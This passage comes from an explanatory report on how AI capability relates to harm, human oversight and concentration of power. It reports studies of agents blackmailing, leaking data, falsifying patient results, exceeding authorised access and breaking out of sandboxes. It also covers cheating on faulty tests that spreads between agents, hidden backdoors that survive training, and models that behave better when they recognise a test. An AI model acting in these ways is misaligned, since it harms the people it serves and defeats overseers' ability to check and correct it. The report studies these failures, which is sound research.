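| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety tests mostly measured capability. Scores for bias and overconfidence had little to do with capability. More capable models did worse on the weapons test and on *sycophancy*, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The weapons result is nearly true by definition, because the test consists of technical questions and correct answers count as unsafe.

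More capable models knew more about ethics but did not act more ethically in the games, though their scores in the games varied little. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge may rise with capability while scores on tests of behaviour may not. They warn against relying on such distinctions without measuring each test. The models they tested are now old, and most could do little as agents.

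### How often agents misbehave

The harm agents do depends on how often they misbehave, how skilfully they do it, and how much people trust them with. Most recent studies measure only how often they misbehave.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) audited several safety tests for agents and also gave 21 models fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone or leak information. Mistral-Large did one or the other in 85% of its decisions, and OpenAI's o3-mini in 1%. Capability, measured by two academic exams, had a rank correlation of −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks, so the more capable models tended to behave worse. But they also tended to do better at customer service tasks, where success had a correlation of +0.60 with capability.

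When the researchers added 19 more models, the correlation with good behaviour shrank to −0.16. Among the new models alone, it was +0.07. The 95% interval for the change runs from −0.25 to +0.78, so the relationship may not have weakened at all.

The audit also gives good reason to distrust correlations from a handful of models. Early on, the researchers compared two of the safety tests on seven models and found a correlation of −0.64, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they repeatedly picked seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the samples had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

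Another approach is to compare each model with its predecessor. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) presents 40 scenarios in which meeting a target gives an agent a reason to break a rule. In one, an agent recruiting for a drug trial must invite at least 50 eligible patients a day or the trial may be cancelled. Only 30 qualify, and another 25 have a test result of 10.5, over the limit of 10. The model Minimax-M2.7 treated the 25 results as data entry errors without evidence and overwrote all of them.

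Across 12 models, the share of runs with deliberate misconduct ranged from zero for Claude Opus 4.7 to 62.8% for Grok 4.20. Li and colleagues also tested an older version in nine product lines. The newer model misbehaved less in five lines and more in four. Only two changes were clearly larger than chance would explain, and both were increases, from 40.0% to 62.8% for Grok and from 6.3% to 21.2% for GPT.

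Other comparisons between releases are much more encouraging. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 exceeded its authorised access in 39% of test scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A developer can therefore make misconduct much rarer while its models improve, but the results for Grok and GPT suggest this does not happen automatically.

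Agents that misbehave often seem able to recognise that their actions were unethical. Li and colleagues had each model judge its own runs afterwards. The larger of two open models from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b, recognised 90% of its misconduct as unethical, compared with 61% for the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Yet the larger model misbehaved slightly more often, in 36% of runs compared with 29%. *Safetywashing* describes a similar gap between moral knowledge and behaviour. In the Qwen family, however, the larger model recognised more of its misconduct and misbehaved less.

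Whether a model misbehaves can depend more on the setting than on the model. In two scenarios with nearly the same data and tools, models manipulated results in 67% of runs for a journal submission but in 5% for a grant renewal. A single misconduct rate for a model is therefore of little use to an employer trying to predict its behavior in a particular job.

### When one agent copies another

Companies increasingly run agents in teams, where misbehavior rates measured on agents working alone can be badly wrong. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty and correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, so an honest agent had to accept the failure or report the fault.

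When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then let agents see a record of their teammates' work. When the record held only honest work, 4% cheated. When it included a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% did. Rejecting the cheats only partly helped. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that saw them in the record still cheated.

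Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents reduced the share of cheats after three rounds from 30% to 12%. When the networked agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. But in a smaller experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record.

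Vaid varied what the agents saw but not how capable they were, so we can't tell from these results whether stronger models copy cheats more. They do show that not every strong model copies. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. It probably could have cheated, since it had identified the fault and had an example to follow. But in an earlier study that Vaid cites, an older Claude model copied cheats far more often than a GPT model did, so which company's models copy less may depend on the task.

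### How skilfully agents misbehave

Some tests can't distinguish an agent that refuses to do harm from one that tries and fails. AgentHarm, one of the tests in the audit, scores an agent by how much of a harmful task it completes, so a failed attempt counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B got the best score of 18 models and was also one of the weakest at science questions. Refusals may explain some of its lead, but the score doesn't show how much.

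Misconduct can become rarer and still do more damage if agents succeed at it more often. Suppose a weak agent attempts something harmful in 10% of its tasks and succeeds one time in ten, so it causes harm in 1% of tasks. If a stronger agent attempts harm in only 4% of tasks but succeeds nine times in ten, it causes harm in 3.6% of tasks, more than three times as often as the weak agent.

More capable models do not always misbehave more subtly. *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in high-pressure dilemmas and distinguished agents that prepared for a violation, for instance by disguising it, from those that simply went ahead. In the Qwen family, larger models and those with greater reasoning ability misbehaved in different ways, but no less overall. The reasoning models were more direct, which would make them easier to catch. The dilemmas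 were extreme and half of the available actions were harmful, so the total rates, as high as 98%, are a poor guide to how often agents would misbehave in ordinary work.

Better models may also misbehave less consistently, as Sohl-Dickstein's "hot mess" theory predicts. Hägele and colleagues tested this by giving models the same question at least 30 times and splitting their errors into a consistent part, called bias, and an inconsistent part, called variance:

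average error = bias² + variance

Suppose an agent should set a thermostat to 20 degrees. One agent always chooses 23, as if it had the wrong goal. Its average squared error is 9, all of it bias. Another agent is unreliable and chooses 17 half the time and 23 the other half. Its average squared error is also 9, but all of it is variance because its average choice is correct.

Hägele and colleagues found that the inconsistent share of errors grew as models reasoned for longer or took more actions on science questions, coding tasks and safety questions. This held even between longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent on easy questions and somewhat less consistent on the hardest, though the trend for hard questions was noisy.

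If this pattern holds for stronger agents on long jobs, a larger share of their failures will look like accidents and a smaller share like a treacherous turn. Both kinds of failure could still become less common, because the finding is only about their shares of the total error. Suppose a small model has an error of 10, half of it inconsistent, and a large model has an error of 2, 80% of it inconsistent. The large model's inconsistent share is higher, but its inconsistent error is 1.6 instead of 5, and its consistent error is 0.4 instead of 5.

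A model can make the same error consistently without having a bad goal, because it may have learned a false fact about chemistry, for example. Agents that are generally inconsistent can also behave very consistently in particular circumstances, like the 94% that cheated after seeing a teammate get away with it.

Skill can also make bad advice more convincing. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as personal advisers, not as agents, on 400 requests for help from people whose options are limited by law, poverty or violence. In one case, a North Korean teenager asked about a suspicious device, and models suggested contacting the local authorities. An AI judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 on several qualities, including whether the user could act on the advice and whether it was safe to follow.

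| Model | User can act on the advice | Caring tone | Safe to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.57 | 2.13 | 1.95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.92 | 3.87 | 2.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.63 | 4.34 | 2.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.75 | 3.71 | 2.59 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4.17 | 4.76 | 3.08 |

From Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.8, advice became more practical but no safer. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.1 Sol, safety improved by about a third as much as practicality did. Across the whole range, safety rises with capability from about 2 for the four weakest models, but it levels off near 3. Tone keeps improving, so the best models sound much more caring than the safety of their advice warrants. Iranmanesh and colleagues did not test whether people are more likely to follow dangerous advice when it sounds kind. If they are, the same dangerous suggestion does more harm when it comes from a better model.

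### What people trust agents with

An agent that runs a company's accounts can do far more damage than one that can only reformat a spreadsheet, and the range of work that agents can do has grown very fast. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

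As with the police cameras, growth on this scale can cancel out a large improvement. Suppose clients give agents every project that agents can do well, which would have been 25 out of 1,000 in 2025 and 413 in 2026. Suppose also that agents misbehave in 39% of those projects in 2025 and 3.1% in 2026, borrowing the rates from the tests of Claude Mythos. Projects with misconduct would rise from about 10 to about 13, even though the rate fell by more than 90%. Agents probably face fewer temptations in real work than in tests, so the true numbers should be smaller.

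This growth raises N, the number of uses in the formula for total harm. It can also raise L, the average loss from each failure, as people hand over more important work. The index measures what agents can do, which is only indirect evidence of N and L, because clients may give agents less work than they can handle or keep them away from anything valuable.

### Separating capability from training

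When a newer model behaves better than an older one, its greater capability may not be the reason. Developers usually improve capability and training for good behaviour at the same time, so a comparison between releases doesn't separate their effects. The table shows how misleading such a comparison can be, using invented figures for the share of tasks in which four versions of a model misbehave.

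| | Little training for good behaviour | Much training for good behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Less capable model | 30% | 10% |
| More capable model | 45% | 15% |

Suppose a company first releases the less capable model with little training, then the more capable one with much training. Misconduct falls from 30% to 15% because the additional training more than offsets the effect of greater capability, which raises misconduct by half at both levels of training. Customers who see only the fall may conclude that smarter models behave better. If the company instead released the less capable model with much training, then the more capable one with little, misconduct would rise from 10% to 45%. Customers might attribute the whole rise to capability, although most of it would come from the reduction in training.

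Comparing models from different companies has the same problem, because companies train their models differently. Wang, Han and colleagues also compared models within each company that had at least four in the sample. The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail or leaks was positive at some companies and negative at others, and averaged −0.14. Models from different companies behaved quite differently even when their exam scores were similar. The most likely explanation is that training matters more than capability here, though the sample included only a few models from each company.

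Researchers would have to test every combination of capability and training to separate their effects. They would take a family of models built in the same way but in several sizes, give copies of each size different amounts of the same training for good behaviour, and test every copy on the same tasks. Comparing different sizes with the same amount of training would show the effect of capability, and comparing copies of the same size with different amounts would show the effect of training.

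Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, has run a small experiment of this kind. He corrected faults in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, using the same training method at every size. He then measured how much computing power each model needed to reach a fixed standard, and fitted the results to a formula:

B = a × N^α

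Here B is the computing power needed for the correction, N is the number of parameters (in the formula for harm, it was the number of uses), and a is a constant. If α is below 1, B grows more slowly than the model, so a developer who increases the computing power for correction in proportion to model size will find the fault easier to correct in bigger models. If α is above 1, B will grow faster than the computing power that developer devotes to correction.

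For false answers, α was −0.05, so the correction needed hardly changed with model size. For risky statements about how the model would behave, α was 0.48, so a model 144 times as large needed only about 11 times as much correction. For sycophancy, the estimate was 0.89, too uncertain to say whether α is below 1. These results are mostly hopeful, but α rose towards 1 among the larger models, and the tests used two-choice questions rather than agent tasks.

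Canale also planted a hidden fault set off by a particular trigger. Training that targeted the trigger removed the fault with 128 to 256 examples. When the trainer did not know the trigger, the fault survived at four of the five sizes. Developers who report a fall in misconduct may likewise have removed mainly the kinds they knew to look for.

The effect of a training method may depend on the model's size. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), training models to answer consistently reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs on smaller models. It did so in none of the runs on models with 70 billion parameters, where reward hacking rose by an average of 23 percentage points. The same training reduced another form of misalignment in all ten runs at that size. A developer who tests a safety method only on small models could therefore make a large one worse. However, *Multimodal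 Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that larger models exploited faulty rewards less, and that improving the reward helped further. With the better reward and 32 billion parameters, the rate was still 11.9%.

Even if no serious company will release a powerful agent without training it to behave, how long an improvement lasts depends on whether it comes from capability itself or from separate training. Good behaviour that came from capability would be hard to remove without making the model less useful, whereas a customer with access to the model may be able to undo separate training. Researchers removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, by training it on ten harmful examples.

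A full comparison would also have to record attempts at misconduct separately from successes, so that models that try to misbehave and fail are not counted as well behaved. It would have to account for models that recognise tests, too. More capable models are better at recognising tests, so misconduct could fall as model size increases in the laboratory but stay the same everywhere else. Canale recommends varying whether the model has reason to think it is being tested and publishing the difference in its behaviour.

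## Whether people still check machines that are usually right

Organisations that use face recognition, automated moderation or agents usually promise that a person will review what the system does. For example, an officer looks at the match before making an arrest, a moderator reads the flagged post, or a developer approves the agent's command. But people may check less carefully when a machine is usually right, a tendency called *automation complacency*, so this safeguard may weaken as the software improves.

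Suppose, with invented figures, that a system handles 10,000 cases and gets 5% of them wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the 500 errors misses 100. Engineers then cut the error rate to 1%. Because the reviewer now rarely finds anything wrong, they pay less attention and catch only 20% of the 100 errors, missing 80. The system makes 80% fewer errors, but the number that get past review has fallen by only 20%. The remaining errors are also the ones nobody expects, so they may do more damage. If each does 25% more harm than before, the total harm hasn't changed.

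If the engineers had only halved the error rate, to 2.5%, the same loss of attention would have doubled the errors let through, to 2.0%. Improvement helps only if it cuts the error rate by a larger factor than it raises the share of errors that reviewers miss.

### Watching for rare failures

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Engineers automate a task because a computer does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure the computer is doing it properly. She wrote that in some cases this is "an impossible task".

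Part of the difficulty is that even highly motivated people can pay attention to a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it, as experiments had shown. An alarm could monitor the display instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much either, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Operators also lose skills they no longer use, and they need those skills most when they take over, because by then something has gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need human help, may need the most spending on operator training.

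Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested the attention of 24 adults in a simple flight simulation. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while a computer monitored four gauges. Sixteen faults appeared on the gauges every ten minutes. The computer fixed either 14 or 9 of them, and the participants had to spot the rest. The number it fixed stayed the same throughout for some participants and alternated every ten minutes for others.

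After about 40 minutes, people with the alternating computer were catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while people with the steady computer caught far fewer. When the computer stopped working altogether for the last 20 minutes, the people who had used the steady computer improved but never caught up.

However, people whose computer always fixed 14 faults did not do significantly worse than those whose computer always fixed nine. The experiment is good evidence that people stop watching a machine that behaves consistently, but it doesn't show that they watch a more reliable machine less closely. The groups were small, and even the more reliable computer failed twice every ten minutes, far more often than a good modern system would.

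A year later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the same effect after about 20 minutes. The effect disappeared when participants had only the gauges to watch. A reviewer with nothing else to do may therefore stay alert, but most officers and developers have other work.

Parasuraman and his colleagues varied the machine's competence. A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments examined how much of the job the machine took over, which is closer to capability. More automation went with better performance while the machine worked (a rank correlation of +0.51) and worse performance when it broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). Both correlations were stronger, at +0.68 and −0.90, in experiments where the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do, though the −0.90 seems to rest on only two experiments.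 Agents choose what to do and then do it, so their users may be badly prepared to take over when an agent fails.

### Recruiters with good and bad advice

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested whether people put in less effort when a machine is more accurate. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, solely on the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's skills, so he knew the right answers. He gave most of the recruiters AI recommendations and told them how accurate the recommendations were.

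| AI advice | Advice correct | Time per application | Recruiters' decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 seconds | 72.3% |
| "Bad" | about 75% | 30 seconds | 75.4% |
| "Good" | about 85% | 19 seconds | 74.4% |
| Nearly perfect | over 99% | 19 seconds | 84.8% |

Recruiters with bad advice clearly took longer than those with good advice. But those with good advice took about as long as those with none, so bad advice seems to have made people work harder, rather than good advice making them lazy. Dell'Acqua also concluded that worse AI can produce better decisions, but the one-point gap in correct decisions could easily be chance. His conclusion rests mainly on a second measure, which accounts for the recruiters' confidence, and the difference on that measure was barely significant.

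Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that even this result would replicate. He adds that the recruiters would have been right 85% of the time if they had always followed the good advice. They were right 74% of the time, so in every 100 applications they overruled about 11 more correct recommendations than wrong ones. Collins would take recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this one.

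The opening example left out this kind of mistake. Suppose the reviewer of the improved system also overturns 1% of its 9,900 correct results. That adds 99 errors, while the reviewer corrects only 20. The system would make 100 errors alone and 179 with the reviewer, so once a system is accurate enough, an ordinary reviewer can add more errors than they correct.

### Errors that look fine

The best recent experiment with a coding agent, *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), tested which errors people notice. It gave 36 people programming tasks to do with an agent. The agent's code was correct, had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, or had a fault that the checks did not detect. Participants readily spotted the first kind of fault but often missed the second while feeling highly confident. Some ran only general checks, and others found evidence of the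 fault but misread it.

Dissanayake and colleagues did not compare better and worse agents, so their experiment can't show that improvement makes people careless. It does suggest that people could catch a smaller share of errors as agents improve, even if they stay just as careful. Suppose that 400 of the 500 errors in the opening example are visible, and the reviewer catches 95% of those and 20% of the 100 silent ones, for a total of 400, or 80%. If engineers then fix every visible error, which is easier because they can see those too, only the silent ones remain. The reviewer still catches 20% of these, so the catch rate falls from 80% to 20%.

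Complacency probably adds to this. In interviews before the experiment, one regular AI user said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless".

People may also check the wrong thing. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some kinds of agent action without looking closely. An agent's command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices approved actions this way more often than those who didn't, so knowing the danger is evidently not enough to make people check.

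The developers were not a representative sample. Approving without looking is also not always careless. Wu and colleagues cite records from millions of sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may be watching the work as a whole instead of judging each request.

More capable agents also produce more to review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that AI output will overwhelm reviewers by its volume long before it becomes too difficult for experts to understand. A developer with eight hours can spend ten minutes on each of 48 changes. If agents produce 480 changes a day, even a conscientious developer has only one minute for each.

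### Where the objection turns

As systems become more capable, the objection that human review no longer protects anyone strengthens while people's checking declines faster than the machine's errors, then weakens once people check so little that their checking can't decline much further. Dell'Acqua's paper contains a mathematical model with the same pattern.

In the model, a reviewer can always find the right answer by making an effort, but would rather avoid that effort. The reviewer therefore checks a recommendation only if the chance that it is wrong is greater than the burden of checking, measured as a fraction of what a right decision is worth. The table shows the results when this burden is 10% and half of all applicants are suitable.

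| Machine's own error rate | Cases the reviewer checks | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0.0% |
| 25% | 80% | 1.0% |
| 12.5% | 41% | 1.6% |
| 6.3% | 20% | 1.1% |
| 3.1% | 10% | 0.7% |

A useless machine does no harm here because the reviewer checks everything. As the machine improves, the reviewer accepts more of its advice, including some that is wrong. After the third row, the machine's gains outweigh the loss of checking. If the effort of checking were only 2%, the worst figure in the last column would be about 0.2% and would come one row later. Easier checking would therefore reduce the danger but delay the point at which it starts to fall.

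Real reviewers are less reliable than the one in the model, who always knows how likely the machine is to be wrong and never makes a mistake when checking. In practice, the turning point also depends on how much else reviewers have to do and how visible the errors are. A rare error that kills someone can outweigh many harmless ones, so total harm may keep growing after the number of errors starts to fall.

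### Ways to keep people checking

The EU's AI Act requires overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on a machine, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes. This requirement may not achieve much. Another AI user interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues knew about the habit and called it "more of a discipline problem".

An employer could test reviewers by adding 400 cases with known errors to the 10,000. This would bring the share of wrong cases back to almost 5% and show how many of the planted errors the reviewer catches. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted cases should damage trust less if reviewers know about them and the employer removes them before anyone acts on them. But a higher error rate may not be enough, since people in the flight simulation who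 had to catch seven faults every ten minutes were no more alert than those who had to catch two. Changing the rate did help, so employers might do better to vary the number of planted cases from week to week. They also need to include silent errors, or they will measure only how well people catch obvious ones.

Random audits, in which a second person thoroughly rechecks a sample of cases, can find errors that nobody thought to plant. They take more work as systems improve. To find 20 errors, an auditor must recheck about 2,500 approved cases if 0.8% of them are wrong, and about 20,000 if 0.1% are wrong.

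Reviewers can save effort by looking only at cases where the machine is unsure. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that, in experiments on checking facts in AI-written sentences, dividing the work this way was more accurate than using people or the AI alone. But the reviewers never see the machine's confident mistakes, and its suggestions can mislead them on the cases they do see. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people given the AI's suggestions on 122 questions where it was unsure adopted them 77% of the time when they were right and 61% of the time when they were wrong.

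Hiding the AI's answer and confidence score seems to reduce over-reliance. In the fact-checking experiments, people relied on the AI too much when they saw both, but not when they saw only the search results and evidence it had found. Research cited in *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) found that designs that force people to think for themselves also reduce over-reliance, though users like them less.

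### When review makes a bad system acceptable

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, others stress that staff may overrule the machine, and a few require "meaningful" human input. Green found that most research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies require. London police, for example, judged matches from a live face recognition system to be correct three times as often as they really were. American judges often overrule risk scores, but typically in harmful ways, such as treating Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

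The London example also shows that people can trust an inaccurate machine too much. The Metropolitan Police's live alerts are now almost always correct, so the same trust in them would mostly be justified. People do sometimes catch errors. Green cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Pennsylvania, which found that users overrode many of the tool's mistakes.

Green also argues that the promise of human review makes governments more willing to adopt faulty tools. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed risk scores in criminal sentencing, reasoning that judges could still decide how much weight to give them. If a tool then causes harm, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the employee who approved the decision.

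Better reviewers would answer only part of this argument. Green thinks a government should not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights, even with human oversight. In the earlier example of a secret police force that hunts dissidents, officers who carefully checked every match would spare some bystanders, but they would also help the force find the dissidents and make the system look more respectable.

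Green would therefore require an agency to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would have to review and approve both before the agency could start using the algorithm. The next software update could make that evidence out of date, because the new version may make different errors and reviewers may check it less. The agency would then have to test the reviewers again as well as the algorithm.

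## Whether capable AI concentrates power or spreads it

Rulers have always depended on other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. Secret police officers, for example, make the arrests as well as checking the software's matches. Capable AI might end that dependence. But AI is also becoming cheaper so quickly that citizens may soon have most of the tools their rulers have.

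### Coercion without cooperation

A ruler who wants to arrest a city's protesters needs police to make the arrests, clerks to keep the files, and soldiers in case the police aren't enough. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI able to do these jobs could let a small group seize power with very little help. They describe three dangers. A head of government might replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to one person. Someone might secretly train widely used systems to serve them. Or a few people might have sole access to AI that plans, hacks or designs weapons far better than anyone else's.

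Suppose an unlawful order succeeds only if 20 commanders all carry it out, and each independently has a 90% chance of obeying. The chance that all 20 obey is about 12%. If machines that always obey replace 15 of them, it rises to about 59%. Real refusals are not independent, since soldiers who see others refuse are more likely to refuse too, but replacing people still leaves fewer who might refuse first.

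Machines could also refuse, if their developers trained them to. But copies of the same model would probably react to an order in the same way, so 15 separate decisions would become one. If the model also had a 90% chance of obeying, the order would succeed 53% of the time, only slightly less often than if the machines always obeyed. Whoever trained the model would greatly influence that decision. Davidson and his colleagues therefore want developers to train models not to help with coups, and to have them audited for secret loyalties. Such audits may be difficult, since the hidden fault in Canale's experiment usually survived training when the trainer did not know its trigger.

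The objection that AI concentrates power grows mainly with capability, because more capable systems can replace people who might have refused orders, such as clerks and eventually soldiers. A face matcher that only becomes more accurate finds suspects faster but still leaves the arrest to people.

### States that no longer need their citizens

Power could also shift without anyone plotting to take it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on them. Governments need workers' taxes, and they have built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Companies need employees, as well as customers with wages to spend. About 60% of US national income has gone to labour for over a century.

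If AI did most of the work, most tax revenue would come from AI profits, and governments would have less reason to keep people educated, healthy and content. Workers could no longer exert pressure by striking. A company that kept its workers out of loyalty would lose business to competitors that replaced theirs with AI, and those competitors could spend their profits lobbying for laws that sped up the replacement. All this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so Kulveit and colleagues think solving alignment for individual systems would not be enough.

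Their main historical evidence is the *rentier state*, a country that lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its people. Citizens of such states tend to participate less in politics, and the government can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Existing democracies would likewise have elections and courts in place before AI revenue arrived. Oil money didn't replace Norway's police, civil servants or most of its other workers, though, so its government still needed its citizens in ways that a government with very capable AI might not.

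### The cost of building the strongest models

Few organisations can afford to compete at the frontier. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion before it starts running, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

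Even large states such as China have trouble keeping up with the leading American AI companies. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. American companies have built every model that has led Epoch AI's capabilities index since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months.

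High costs limit who can build the strongest models, but they don't determine who can use them. Chip factories also cost billions, yet people all over the world buy the chips. The cost matters more if companies keep their best models for themselves or a government takes control of them.

### What Chinese police bought after protests

The best direct evidence that AI strengthens rulers comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied whether local unrest leads the police to buy face recognition, and whether those purchases reduce later unrest. They identified 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from a database of news reports. They compared these with government purchasing records, which included 28,023 public security contracts with companies that make face recognition software.

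The police bought more after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, a district below the level of a province, rose by one standard deviation, purchases in the next quarter rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. By the paper's summary figures, about 18 more incidents led to roughly 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 a quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher in the quarters before the unrest.

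Unrest might not be the cause, though, since a fast-growing city could have both more protests and a richer police department. The researchers therefore looked at unrest caused by the weather. When protests are breaking out elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether people in a particular city join in, but it gives the police no other obvious reason to buy software. An algorithm chose the combinations of 18 weather measures that best predicted unrest, and the researchers estimated how purchases responded to the unrest those combinations predicted.

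This gave a larger effect, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. However, the method splits the data at random, and the median estimate across 100 different splits was 0.24. The lower figure seems safer, but either supports the conclusion that unrest leads to purchases.

Testing whether the software works is harder, because the places with the most unrest buy the most software, which could make software look like a cause of protests. Beraja and colleagues compared how weather that usually brings people out to protest affected prefectures with more and less software. The table shows how much of the weather's effect disappeared with each additional standard deviation of past software purchases.

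| Past purchases | Reduction in the weather's effect on unrest |
|---|---|
| Face recognition bought by the police | 25% |
| Face recognition and surveillance cameras bought together by the police | 62% |
| Face recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools | 5%, which could be chance |

Cameras without the software made no clear difference. The last row helps rule out the possibility that places that buy new technology are calmer simply because they are better governed.

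The study also offers some support for the worry about coercion without cooperation. A year after buying face recognition, police departments hired fewer officers, and more of those they hired worked at desks instead of on patrol. Two years after winning their first contract from police in a place with recent unrest, companies had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49%, and had become three times as likely to start exporting. Spending on repression therefore helped pay for better software, some of which may have helped other governments.

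Unlike the weather, software purchases were under police control, so something else about the heavy buyers could explain why they had less unrest. In the main analysis, the estimate for face recognition without cameras is only just distinguishable from chance. If the police who bought software also became better at keeping protests out of the news, the data would exaggerate how well the software worked. The researchers reply that China has generally not censored news of local unrest, and that protests, demands and threats all show similar patterns.

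The study also covers only one country, and its data end in 2020, before language models were in wide use. The effect may be smaller where courts can release protesters and punish the police. The researchers do not think China's stability depends mainly on AI. Most importantly for this report, they counted contracts and did not measure how accurate the software was. They have good evidence that more face recognition makes repression easier, but they did not test whether improving its accuracy has the same effect.

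### Whether people would resist

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, with feedback that worsens the slide but none that slows it. In the past, people have responded to new technology by organising, protesting and changing the law. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as an open door that people can choose not to walk through. But he also thinks that fear of advanced AI could itself cause major conflict before the technology arrives.

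This is a fair criticism of any forecast that leaves politics out. But opposition doesn't always slow deployment. In China, protests led the police to buy more surveillance software, and the software seems to have made later protests less likely. Resistance is more likely to work where protesters can also vote the government out or take it to court. Jedlička himself expects AI to develop differently under different kinds of government, and those differences could grow if AI helps autocrats suppress opposition while democracies regulate the technology.

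### How fast AI is getting cheaper

One argument that AI spreads power is that it is getting cheaper. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

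That example is unusually favourable because the cost fell 725-fold, while the average rate would have produced a fall of less than 50-fold. The cost of reaching a given level of performance also falls more slowly over time, from about 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates ranging from about threefold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. One reader commented on Roodman and Bye's article that AI companies may be selling at a loss, and another that the price per answer leaves out the cost of having people check the work.

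Even if the true rate were half as fast, people could soon afford abilities that are now expensive. They may not need a company's permission either, because anyone can download an *open-weight model* and run it on their own computers. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Models small enough for a home computer with a good graphics card have caught up with the frontier within a year.

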